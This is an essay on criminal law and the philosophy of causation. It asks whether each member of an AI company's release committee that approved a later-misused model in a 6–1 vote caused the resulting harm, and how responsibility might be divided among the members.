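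Others adjust the but-for test so that several acts are all causes if the result survives the removal of any one of them but not the removal of all of them. This seems to work for A, B, C and D, but the group A, B, C and E also meets the test. If any one of those four votes is removed, the proposal still passes, but if all four are removed, only D's vote is left, so it fails. E therefore becomes a cause again, unless whoever applies the test already knows that votes against a proposal do not belong in the group.

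A third approach is to say that each approval made the harmful decision more likely. That is true, but making an injury more likely is not the same as causing it, and critics say the approach turns crimes of causing harm into crimes of creating danger. The BGH noted in the leather-spray case that German courts had not accepted increased risk as a substitute for causation when someone fails to act.

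Puppe rejects the idea that a cause must be necessary for the result. Three approvals were enough, so she groups A's vote with B's and C's and ignores D's. Within that group, A's vote is necessary. She can do the same for B, C and D, each grouped with two others, but not for E. Her test is closely related to the NESS test, covered in the next section. Knauer objected that she gets rid of the surplus vote simply by refusing to mention it. Narjes answers that Puppe leaves out D's vote only while examining someone else's, and that D's vote counts when she groups it with A's and B's. Narjes knows of only one German author who considers the possibility that surplus votes are not causes.

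### What would English and American courts do?

American federal law offers the members their best chance with this defense. In *Burrage*, the heroin case, the justices pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" in the statute but did not. They left open whether to apply the exception for causes that are each sufficient alone, like the stab and the gunshot, because no expert would say that the heroin alone would have killed the user. An approval in a 6–1 vote would not fit that exception either. But *Burrage* would not settle a prosecution under state law, and some states accept a substantial contribution as a cause.

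English courts generally demand less. Simester explains in *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (2017) that if a physical chain leads from an act to an injury, the act only has to have made a more than trivial contribution to the injury, and need not have been necessary or sufficient for it. In *Smith* (1959), a man stabbed another with a bayonet. The people who carried the victim to the medical station dropped him twice, and the medical officer gave him the wrong treatment. He might have lived with better care, but the wound was still bleeding when he died, and the court upheld the murder conviction. In *White* (1910), by contrast, a son poisoned his mother's drink, but she died of a heart attack before the poison could work, so he had not killed her.

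Simester also imagines a row of falling dominoes that splits into two branches and then rejoins. Where the branches meet, two dominoes strike the next one, and both cause it to fall although neither was needed. A committee member's vote doesn't physically push anything, though a prosecutor would like to compare it to one of those two dominoes. Someone adds the vote to a total, and someone else acts on the total, so a forensic scientist could not trace the sixth approval to the injury as one can trace a bullet.

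The prosecutor might do better by appealing to fairness. Rasiah's *Causation in homicide* discusses English cases in which judges treated causation partly as a matter of judgement. In one of them, the Court of Appeal relied on "the collective good sense and fairness of the jury". In *Wilson* (2019), an uninsured driver doing 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone killed a pedestrian who had run into the road. A collision at 40 was at least four times as likely to be fatal as one at 30, but the pedestrian might still have died at 30. The judges upheld the conviction anyway. They were interpreting a single driving offence, and Rasiah leaves open whether their approach applies elsewhere.

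English judges require much stronger proof that a failure to act caused the harm. Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend drugs and did not get her medical help when she fell ill, and she died. A medical expert put her chance of survival with treatment at 90%. In 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed Broughton's manslaughter conviction, because 90% was not enough to prove that his failure had been a significant cause of her death. If the leather-spray directors had been tried in England, prosecutors would have faced similar doubts about whether a recall would have reached each customer in time.

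Prosecutors in both countries can avoid the but-for test by relying on complicity, which means helping or encouraging someone else's crime. An Alabama court explained the rule in 1894 proceedings against a judge named Tally. Several men had set out to kill someone, and Tally told a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning the victim. The court held that Tally's help was enough if it made the killing easier, even if the victim would have died without it. In *Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court likewise said that prosecutors need not prove that help or encouragement affected the outcome.

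Complicity has other requirements that are stricter. Someone must have committed a crime, and the accomplice must have intended to help or encourage it. A member who approved a model to give a terrorist access to it would have that intention, but six members who believed the safeguards were probably adequate would not. Under *Jogee*, their foresight of misuse is not itself intention, though a jury may treat it as evidence of intention.

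### How would the 6–1 vote fare?

| Approach | Would an approving vote be enough of a contribution? | What else would the prosecution need? |
|---|---|---|
| German co-perpetration | Probably, if the members decided together | Intention, at least in the sense of accepting the harm |
| The BGH's reasoning on negligence | Probably | Carelessness by each member |
| Renzikowski's joint negligence | Yes, if a court accepted the doctrine | A forbidden risk and harm that each member could foresee |
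| Puppe's test of causation | Yes | Intention or carelessness, depending on the charge |
| The but-for rule in *Burrage* | Probably not | The case would fail on causation |
| English contribution standard | Uncertain | The mental element of the offence |
| Complicity | Yes, if it helped or encouraged a crime | Someone else's crime and an intention to assist it |

Few members of a release committee will have the intention needed for complicity or for co-perpetration of intentional crimes, so these would rarely matter in practice. The realistic charge is carelessness, and this is where countries differ most. A German court would probably reject the defence that one vote made no difference, an American court that followed *Burrage* would probably accept it, and an English court would have little to guide it. The seventh member, who voted against release, is in a better position because, according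 to Narjes, hardly anyone in Germany disputes that a vote against a decision is not a cause of it.

### Why a release is not a failed recall

By 12 May 1981 the directors had been receiving reports of sick customers for about half a year, and no change to the recipe had stopped the reports. A release committee usually has test results and a forecast instead. Its judgement of "probably adequate" may be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

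The Mainz convictions fit this distinction. They covered only injuries after 14 February 1981, when the company learned of a particular injury, and none of those customers had suffered in the first months. So the case supports punishing people who leave a product on the market after it has begun to hurt its users, but is little help in judging those who put it there in good faith.

The closest counterpart in an AI company is therefore a later meeting, at which the people in charge read reports of harm and leave the model online. A prosecutor might find that case easier. The BGH rejected the legal scholar Schünemann's argument that a manufacturer's duty ends when the goods leave its control, partly because complaints collect at the manufacturer and dealers are likely to heed its recall. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it. Each harmful answer the model produced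 after the meeting might resemble the ten cans sold later rather than the 28 already in the shops. If the company had published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, it would have less control than the spray maker had.

The spray's victims had also used it as intended, which the judges noted. In the release committee example, someone deliberately gets past the safeguards, so a court might decide that this person's choice, rather than the release, caused the injuries.

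Finally, the four managers ran the companies that sold the spray, and the judges treated the companies' production and sales as the managers' own acts. Anthropic's CEO is in a similar position, but an employee who sits on an advisory group is not. The BGH acquitted the nearest counterpart to a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the head of the laboratory, who had advised the directors against a recall.

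## Which test of causation counts every vote in a lopsided majority?

The judges in the leather-spray case were sure that each director's inaction counted, but they never explained how an act can be a cause if the outcome would have happened without it. Legal theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain this, often using votes as their example. Under their main alternatives to the but-for test, each of the six votes for approval in the 6–1 decision contributed to the release, and the vote against it did not. These tests are less reliable when the person only gave advice or sat on a board that did nothing.

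Six members, A to F, approved the model, and one, G, voted against it. Under the but-for test, none of the seven votes counts as a cause, because the release needed only four approvals.

### Any four approvals were enough

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The idea comes from Hart and Honoré, and Wright worked it out in detail in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). An act is a cause of a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without the act.

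A's approval passes this test. Together with the approvals of B, C and D, and the rule that four approvals are enough, it guaranteed the release whatever E, F and G did. Without A's approval, the set has only three approvals and no longer guarantees the release. The same is true of the other five members who approved. The six approvals form 15 different groups of four, and each approval belongs to ten of them. G's vote fails the test because any set that contains it is either sufficient without it or not sufficient at all.

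Hart and Honoré's looser but-for test ran into trouble because it required imagining away exactly two of the other approvals. The NESS test leaves every vote in place. E's and F's approvals don't affect whether A, B, C and D supplied enough votes between them. A's vote was necessary for that set of four to be sufficient, but not for the release. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, call this weak necessity.

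Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, compares voting to one of Wright's examples, in which seven people each emit one unit of pollution at the same moment and five units are enough to injure someone. No single unit was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be strange to say that nobody's pollution caused the injury. Nick also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hundred people are trapped in a well that is filling with water. A lift will raise them if four people stand on a platform, and five jump on. Nobody would praise four rescuers but refuse to praise five. Because this example involves praise, it removes the suspicion that people count surplus votes as causes only when they want someone to blame.

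### Does the NESS test let in too much?

A sufficient set can include irrelevant facts. Four approvals and a plate of sandwiches were enough to release the model, but the four approvals were enough on their own, so the sandwiches are not a necessary part of the set.

The NESS test also counts the engineers who trained the model and the electricity that kept it running as causes, because the model could not have hurt anyone without them. A defender of the test can accept this. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) describes a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. A road engineer may blame the sharp bend, a politician the drinking age and a psychologist a recent break-up, and all of them may be right. A long list of causes does little harm as long as nobody treats being on it as proof of fault. But a prosecutor who shows only that A's vote was a NESS cause has not shown that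 A is any more at fault than the engineers.

### Changing other votes to see whether one matters

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, took a different approach in a 2005 definition, which keeps the but-for question but lets someone ask it in altered circumstances. The first step is to build a causal model, which is a list of variables and the equations that connect them. Here the variables are the seven votes and the release, and the only equation is that the release happens if at least four members approve.

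An act is then a cause of a result if it meets three conditions. First, both the act and the result must have happened. Second, there must be some way of fixing other variables, perhaps at values they did not actually have, so that changing the act would change the result. If the act is left unchanged, the result must still happen when all or only some of those variables are fixed in that way, even if any of the remaining variables are also held at their actual values. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a match can be a cause of a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

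If E and F switched to voting against, the count would be 4–3 and the release would depend on A's vote. As long as A approves, the release goes ahead whether one, both or neither of them switches. A's vote is therefore a cause, and by the same test so are the other five approvals. G's vote would not help the release under any arrangement of the other votes.

An early version of the definition went wrong because it lacked the rule about making only some of the changes. Suppose one man loads a gun for a second man, who never fires it, while a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. The early version counted the loading as a cause of the prisoner's death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The rule excludes the loading, because if the only change is that the third man doesn't fire, the prisoner lives even though the second man's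 gun is loaded.

The 2005 definition still has a problem when voters have more than two options. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats an objection from the philosopher Livengood. If one candidate beats another 17–2, the two votes for the loser are not causes of the victory under the definition, but they become causes if a third candidate is added and gets no votes. This is because the definition allows us to imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate. The winner would then lead the third candidate 9–8, and one of the loser's voters could create a tie by switching too.

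The same could happen to G. Suppose the committee chose by plurality between releasing the model, releasing it with stricter safeguards and holding it back, and G alone voted for stricter safeguards. If two of the other six had voted to hold the model back and one had joined G, plain release would have won with three votes, and the other options would have had two each. If G had then switched to holding the model back, that option would have tied with plain release at three votes each. By this reasoning, G's vote for stricter safeguards helped cause the release without them.

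### A cause, or part of one?

Halpern's 2015 version avoids this result by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. G no longer counts as a cause, but neither does A alone, because the argument for A relied on an imagined 4–3 vote rather than the actual 6–1. The causes are now the smallest groups of approvals that would have stopped the release if they had all been switched. Any three of the six approvals form such a group, so there are 20 groups, and each approval belongs to ten of them. Halpern calls each vote in such a group part of a cause, and observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

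A would be partly right to say that only the group caused the release. In a 4–3 vote each approving member could have stopped the release alone, while in the 6–1 vote none could, and this version reflects that difference where the 2005 one does not. But no single group was the cause, since 20 overlapping trios qualify equally. Nor is A in the same position as G, whose vote belongs to none of the trios. A yes-or-no test of causation cannot settle whether a member with less power over the result bears less responsibility for it, because that is a question about how to divide responsibility.

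The label also depends on how someone sets up the model. Halpern shows that adding variables for how a result came about can turn part of a cause into a cause. But if the model has a variable for each possible number of approvals, A's vote becomes a cause by itself, and so does G's dissenting vote. If G switches to approval while the variable for seven approvals is held at its actual value of "no", the variable for six approvals also becomes "no", and the model yields no release. This is the same mistake as treating the exact 4–1 count as the result to be explained, which made the dissenter a cause in the German debate. Halpern considers the dependence on a model a virtue because people can argue openly about which model fits, though in court each side would presumably propose its own.

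### Did the votes cause the decision at all?

In the draft paper *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, Berker (2025) argues that all these tests check for the wrong relation. Socrates' death made his wife Xanthippe a widow, though no process carried an effect from his body to her. Philosophers call this relation grounding, and Berker thinks votes ground a result rather than cause it.

The but-for question is a bad test of grounding. If two people are in a room, the presence of either one makes it true that somebody is there, even though somebody would still be there if one of them left. Similarly, if four of the five people in a room are right-handed, each of the four helps to make it true that most of them are, even though three would be enough for a majority.

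Berker treats a 4–1 vote on a committee of five in the same way. Three yes votes were enough to pass the proposal, and the four yes votes contain four different trios, with each vote belonging to three of them. The NESS test would pick out the same trios, and the two approaches rarely differ. They do differ when a proposal passes if either the chair or any two members approve it. Suppose the chair and one other member approve. On Berker's account, the other member helped to determine the result because two members approved. Under the NESS test, that member's vote was not a cause because the chair's vote was enough alone.

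In *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) call every winning vote "pivotal" when an option wins by one vote, because those votes are jointly sufficient and each is necessary. Berker would even drop the word, objecting that if every winning vote is pivotal, none of them stands out, and that the votes decided the matter together. His complaint about the word is fair, but each of those voters could still have changed the result, whereas A could not.

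A dissenter might also seem to help ground the approval. If a decision is not final until all seven members have voted, G's vote helps complete the procedure. One of Berker's replies is that G contributes by having voted at all, not by having voted against.

The larger difficulty for a release committee is that Berker explains how votes make it true that the committee approved the model, while the injuries came later and had ordinary causes. A could accept Berker's account and say, "I helped make the decision, but the decision caused the injuries, and I did not." Answering A requires the further principle that whoever helps make up a cause contributes to its effects. The principle is plausible, since the committee's approval consisted only of the votes and the rule for counting them. People also seem to rely on it. Berker points out that after a 6–3 US Supreme Court ruling, they praise or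 blame all six justices in the majority, and would want to know whether any of them had a conflict of interest.

### When one cause gets in first

Suppose the members vote in turn and A, B, C and D approve first. Wright says that if five units of the pollution injure someone before the last two arrive, only those five are causes. By the same reasoning, E and F might say that the decision had already been made when they voted.

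Whether they are right depends on the committee's rules, as both Nick and Berker argue. If the fourth approval settles the matter at once, later votes come too late to cause the decision. If the decision takes effect only when everyone has voted, the order makes no difference and all six votes count as causes. The political theorist Richard Tuck went further, holding that the votes counted first, up to the number needed to win, are always the effective ones, even in a written ballot. F's responsibility would then depend on the order in which someone happened to unfold the ballots, which is hard to believe. Nick accepts that a late vote may sometimes not be a cause, but adds that the voter can still deserve blame for taking the risk, since voters seldom know that their votes will be superfluous.

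Halpern raises a harder case of pre-emption, in which one cause takes effect before another can. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, so the NESS test seems to make Claire's act a cause. Wright replied that the sufficient set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that someone who drinks deadly poison will die whether or not she is alive when it takes effect, so the extra condition adds nothing unless Wright explains what "sufficient" means.

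Wright later explained that a set is sufficient only if it completes a causal process. It is not enough that the result follows from the set logically. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) defines this idea precisely, using the same kind of equations as Halpern and treating a long process as a chain of direct causes. The chain from the poison to Pamela's death is broken because the poison never took effect.

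A release can be pre-empted too. If thieves had already put a copy of the model online and the attacker used that copy, none of the six votes would be a cause of the injuries. The committee's approval would have been enough to give the attacker access, but the attacker would have got it from the stolen copy instead.

### When two people must both approve

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a release, so each approval is a but-for cause of it. Halpern and Beckers prove that a but-for cause also passes their tests. The officer could still offer the excuse that the CEO would have found someone more willing to approve.

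Beckers discusses a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses courage. The victim would have died either way, but the trainee's shot clearly caused the death. The officer is in the same position. Under the NESS test, the two approvals actually given were sufficient together, and neither was sufficient alone. Both versions of Halpern's definition let us hold fixed the fact that the CEO appointed no replacement, and the release then depends on the officer. So the excuse that someone else would have done it does not rule out causation if nobody else did it. In the 6–1 vote, the other members did approve, so Halpern's later version treats A's vote differently from the officer's approval.

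### When an adviser influences the person who decides

An adviser at OpenAI cannot authorise a release, so they can contribute to one only by influencing the decision of the CEO or the CEO's delegate. Beckers' causal chains fit this well, since they require the advice to be a cause of the decision and the decision to be a cause of the release. The decision is clearly a cause of the release, but whether the advice was a cause of the decision depends on what the decider did with it.

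If the CEO would have refused without a favourable recommendation, the recommendation is a cause under every test. The CEO may instead have had two reasons to approve, each sufficient on its own, such as the recommendation and a promise to a large customer. The decision is then overdetermined, and the tests give different results, as they do for A's vote. If the CEO had already decided and nothing the advisers wrote could have influenced the decision, the recommendation was not a cause.

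Suppose the advisers write a favourable memo and the CEO, who would have followed it, approves the release without opening it. The unread memo surely did not cause the release, and the NESS test gives that result. The 2005 definition gives the opposite result in an abstract example by Beckers that has the same structure. Under that definition, the memo counts as a cause because the release would have depended on its recommendation if the CEO had read it. Such conflicts may be unusual. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, found conditions under which a NESS-style test and the Halpern–Pearl definition give the same result, and all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

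The NESS test can count too much as a cause. Suppose an adviser objects to a model, the company adds a safeguard in response, and the CEO is satisfied and releases the model. If nobody had objected, the CEO would have released it without the safeguard. The objection caused the safeguard, and the safeguard was a cause of the approval, so by Beckers' chain the objection was a cause of the release. That is perverse, because the adviser did the job well and could not have brought about a release that was coming anyway. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this problem because it doesn't always count a cause of a cause as a cause. Beckers solves it by adding a condition to the NESS test. An act is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the same result by the same route or a shortened version of it. The adviser's silence would have led directly to release, so the objection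 no longer counts as a cause. A's vote still does, because a vote against a model does not lead to its approval by any route.

All these answers still depend on how the CEO would have responded to different advice. Unlike a committee's voting rule, that response can't easily be written as an equation.

### When a board stays silent

The nine directors in the earlier example needed five votes to reverse a release, and none of them raised the matter. Any five silent directors were enough to keep the release in place, because the other four could not have reversed it. Each director's silence is a necessary part of such a group of five, so all nine contributed under the NESS test. All nine also contributed under the 2005 definition, because each would have been decisive if four others had voted for reversal.

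The trouble is where to stop. Halpern imagines a hospital with a hundred doctors, one of whom forgets to treat a patient. The other 99 did not treat the patient either, and the tests so far give no reason to leave them out. Regulators, journalists and the company's own staff might likewise have stopped the release. (*Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a later article by Wright, treats overdetermined omissions as the most difficult cases of all.)

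Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock developed one remedy, which is to consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and leave other doctors' patients alone, so only the assigned doctor's failure to treat a patient is a cause. Whether a director's silence is a cause would then depend on the director's role. OpenAI's board does not have to review every release, so silence about a routine one is normal, but silence after a report that the safeguards had failed would be abnormal.

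This gives a sensible answer, but it brings the directors' duties into the test of causation, when the point of asking about contribution separately was to leave duty and fault until later. Halpern also admits that someone can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable standard of normality. It seems cleaner to count all nine directors as contributors, along with the regulators, and then ask which of them had a duty to act.

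Normality could even excuse the whole committee. In another of Halpern's examples, Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was careless, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire, but if he acted maliciously, the law traditionally does not treat it as one. The attacker who got past the model's safeguards also acted deliberately. But for Halpern, whether something is normal depends partly on how often it happens and partly on whether it is wrong, and here the two conflict. The attack was wrong, but the company expected people to try, which is why the committee had a report about misuse to consider.

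### Where the tests agree

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that one definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. The Halpern–Pearl definition has been useful. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a tool at IBM that uses an approximation of it to find errors in hardware designs. Intuitions about examples are a weaker guide. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, complained that the legal philosopher Michael Moore relied too much on his own intuitions when he rejected the NESS test. So an answer deserves more confidence if tests built on different ideas all give it.

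| Act | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving in a 4–3 vote | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Approving in a 6–1 vote | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Voting against, with two options | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Giving one of two required approvals | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
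| The same, with a willing replacement available | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Deciding alone after taking advice | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Giving advice without which the decider would have refused | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Giving advice when the decider had another sufficient reason | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Writing favourable advice that the decider never read | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
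| Staying silent as one of nine directors | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

The answers for the unread memo and the silent director are the least secure, because they depend on the choice of test or on what counts as normal. The answer for A is firmer. A newer, different analysis by Andreas and Guenther (2022) leaves out whether the result occurred and tests whether the act would bring it about. If we know only that B, C and D approved, the outcome is open, and A's approval settles it.

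That leaves the but-for test as the exception, and A would have to explain why anyone should trust it here when it also implies that the trainee's shot did not cause the victim's death. Under Halpern's 2015 version, A could accept that the shot was a cause and still deny that one vote in a 6–1 majority was. But even then, A's vote was part of a cause, unlike G's.

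## How should responsibility be divided among the members?

Most tests of causation count A's approval in the 6–1 vote as a cause of the release, just as they would count an approval in a 4–3 vote, although A had less power to stop the release. Several theorists have tried to quantify that difference. Others think it is a mistake to divide responsibility at all.

### How many votes would have to change?

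Under the 2005 definition of causation, A's vote was a cause because the release would have depended on it if two other members had switched sides. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines the degree of responsibility for such an act as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes, such as switched votes, that would make the act pivotal. An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

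In a 4–3 vote each approval is already pivotal, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. At 5–2 one other member would have to switch, which gives 1/2. At 6–1 two would have to switch, so A's degree is 1/3, and at 7–0 it would be 1/4. G, who voted against the release, gets 0.

These numbers do not add up to one. In a 4–3 vote, the four approvers' numbers total four, and in a 6–1 vote, the six approvers' numbers total two. The formula measures how close each vote came to deciding the result, and several votes can be equally close. It doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so A's 1/3 doesn't mean that the other two-thirds belong to somebody else. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

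The order of the fractions is more reliable than their exact values. Halpern later admitted that the definition was "naive" and suggested that in some settings responsibility should halve with each extra change, which would give A 1/4 instead of 1/3. The formula also gives a degree of 1 to both the only voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election, even though each winning voter in the second election had help from 99 others.

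### What did the member expect?

Members who vote simultaneously don't know the count when they vote. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second number, the degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

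Suppose A thought that approving was equally likely to lead to a 4–3 or a 7–0 result. A's degree of blame for the release is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625, even if the count turns out to be 6–1.

A's blame for the injuries also depends on how likely A thought they were. If A put the chance that the release would hurt anyone at one in a hundred, the same calculation gives 0.00625, since in the other 99 cases there would be no injuries to be responsible for. That is very low for someone who helped to approve a harmful release. Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be calculated from the beliefs A should have had, or from the beliefs a person would have after the event, and either can raise the figure.

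A member's share of responsibility can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated before or after the harm occurs. In another of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on a field, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before he falls ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributed to him is $100. People injured by a model would prefer the second calculation, but a member deciding how to vote can only use the first.

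The degree of blame is also awkward to apply to committees, because it is lower for members who think poorly of their colleagues. A member who was certain that everyone else would approve gets a degree of only 0.25 for the release, even if that low opinion was a reason to read the report more carefully.

### What did the member risk?

Another approach is to estimate how much harm a member could expect to cause by approving, instead of dividing up the harm that happened. The estimate is the harm the release would cause multiplied by the chance that the member's vote will be pivotal.

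A's vote is pivotal if exactly three of the other six members approve. If each approves independently with probability p, the chance of this is 20 × p³ × (1 − p)³, where 20 is the number of ways to choose three members out of six. When p is 0.5, the chance is about 31%. When p is 0.9, it is about 1.5%, because the other six will rarely split evenly.

Even a 1.5% chance of deciding the outcome matters when the possible harm is very large. Suppose A believes that the release has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths from the release is then 100, and A's approval adds about 1.5 of them. Few people would consider that trivial.

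A also has to multiply the model's benefits by the same 1.5% chance of being pivotal. So if the expected harm of the release outweighs its expected benefits, the same is true of A's approval, however unlikely it is to decide the outcome. The small chance matters only when A compares the harm with things that don't depend on the outcome, such as an evening spent reading the report or the irritation of a CEO who wants to launch. Compared with an expected loss of 1.5 lives, neither is much of a reason to approve a model that A thinks is too dangerous.

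This result depends heavily on the assumption that the members decide independently. Their votes will probably be correlated, because they have all read the same report and work for or with the same people. Suppose each of A's six colleagues still approves 90% of the time, but all six always vote alike. They never split three against three, so A's vote is never pivotal and its expected harm is zero.

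Correlation can also make A more likely to be pivotal. Suppose four reports in five are so reassuring that everyone approves, while the fifth divides the committee so badly that each vote is like a coin toss. Each colleague still approves 90% of the time overall, but A is now pivotal in about 31% of votes on divisive reports, and so in about 6% of all votes, four times as often as before. Since A has seen the report, A should use the 31% figure rather than the 6% average if "probably adequate" is the sort of phrase that divides this committee.

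The reason the members vote alike also matters. If they all follow the CEO, A's refusal does not change the outcome. If they tend to follow whoever raises the first serious objection, A may have more influence than any formula for simultaneous votes would suggest.

Expected harm also leaves open whether A is more responsible if the model actually causes harm. It measures only the risk A took in approving the model, and that risk would have been the same if no attacker had ever got past the safeguards.

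### Can each member have a share of the cause?

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, want shares that add up to one. They start from the NESS test and count the sufficient groups in which each act is necessary. In the 6–1 vote, each approval is necessary in ten groups of four. The counts for the six approvals total 60, so A's share is 10/60, or one-sixth.

This method divides responsibility equally among those who approved when all votes have equal weight, so it is more useful when some members have more power than others. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five in which a proposal passes if the first member supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. The first member's vote is necessary in 11 sufficient groups (groups whose votes are enough to pass the proposal), and each of the other members' votes is necessary in three. The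 first member's share of responsibility is therefore 11/23, and the others have 3/23 each. The same calculation produces the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a standard measure of power in voting bodies.

The shares depend heavily on which groups are counted. Some of those 11 groups include a surplus vote. If one counted only groups in which every vote was necessary, the first member's share would fall to 1/13 and the others would have 3/13 each. Braham and van Hees reject that version because it gives the smallest share to the person who could pass the proposal alone.

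Felsenthal and Machover (2008) responded to an early version of the paper in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, which compares two committees of three. The first needs two votes to pass a proposal, the second needs all three, and everyone on both committees votes in favour. Each member's share is a third in both committees, although only members of the second could have blocked the proposal alone.

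They would therefore start with a measure in which the members' scores need not add up to a fixed total. It considers every group of actual supporters large enough to pass the proposal, and a member's score is the proportion of those groups in which that member is necessary. Each member of the first committee scores 1/2, and each member of the second scores 1. In the 6–1 vote there are 22 such groups (15 of four members, six of five and one of six). A is necessary in ten of them, so A scores about 0.45.

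| Vote | Degree of responsibility | Felsenthal and Machover's measure | Share of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5–2 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 1/5 |
| 6–1 | 1/3 | 0.45 | 1/6 |
| 7–0 | 1/4 | 0.31 | 1/7 |

All three numbers fall as the majority grows. At 4–3, when any member who approved could have stopped the release, the first two are 1, but the third is lower because three other people also approved.

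Felsenthal and Machover also show that fixed shares can give absurd results. Suppose seven shareholders hold 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and all of them support a proposal that needs 11. The largest shareholder's share of the cause is 11/23, or 47.8%. If that shareholder buys one more vote from a small holder and everyone again votes in favour, the share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%. If a regulator divided fines this way, a river's worst polluter could pay less by taking over a smaller polluter and dumping both firms' waste.

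Their own measure treats every possible division of the votes as equally likely and ignores any connections between the voters, which is a weakness when it is applied to a release committee. It therefore gives 0.31 for a 7–0 vote, the same as the chance of being pivotal when every colleague votes by coin toss. Felsenthal and Machover present the measure as a benchmark for cases where nothing else is known, so it is less suitable when an investigator has, for example, the minutes of the committee's last thirty meetings.

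The two pairs also disagree about what they have measured. Felsenthal and Machover define a voter's responsibility as the size of the voter's causal contribution. Braham and van Hees say that their causal shares are not degrees of responsibility, because authority, initiative and voluntariness matter too. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, stands by silently. The order and the silence have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible. A board that could have reversed a release but let it stand might be in a similar position to the senior officer.

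Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that causation doesn't come in degrees. The proposed measures of degrees of causation give very different results, and they see no good way to choose between them. They also think people can explain differences in blame without any such measure. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake, but nearly all of the second person's poison evaporates. The first is more to blame because he caused more pollution, and we don't need to add that he was more of a cause of it.

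That answer works for the lake but not for the committee, because no member's vote caused more injuries than another's. If Baron and colleagues are right, any difference in blame among the six must come from something other than causation, such as how carefully each read the report.

### Is each member fully responsible?

On the opposing view, each of the six members is fully responsible for the release, and the other five approvals do not reduce that responsibility. Braham and van Hees allow for this view, saying that a person with only part of the causal share may still bear the whole responsibility.

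The case against dividing responsibility is easiest to see with two killers. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, someone who shoots a victim dead has a degree of responsibility of 1. If a second person fires an equally deadly shot at the same instant, the degree drops to 1/2 for each of them. The first killer has acted in the same way and with the same motive, and it is hard to believe that a second murderer makes the first less responsible. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their formula often conflicts with the law in such cases. They quote an American principle of tort law under which a defendant's responsibility "does not decrease just because another wrongdoer was also" a cause of the injury.

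Dividing responsibility also seems to reward large committees, since each member's degree of responsibility falls as the committee grows, even though the model is just as dangerous. Each member who joins in a 7–0 approval has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. If the company enlarged the committee to 15, required eight votes and got a 15–0 approval, the figure would be 1/8. The chance of being pivotal shrinks much faster, from about 1.5% to less than 0.02% if the colleagues each approve independently with probability 0.9.

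A defender of the formula could correctly reply that surplus votes, not the size of the committee, cause the dilution. If the rules required all 15 members to agree, every approval would be pivotal and every member would have a degree of 1. The formula is useful for showing that members of a large majority have less power over the result than people who can each veto it, but having less power does not by itself make what a member did less wrong.

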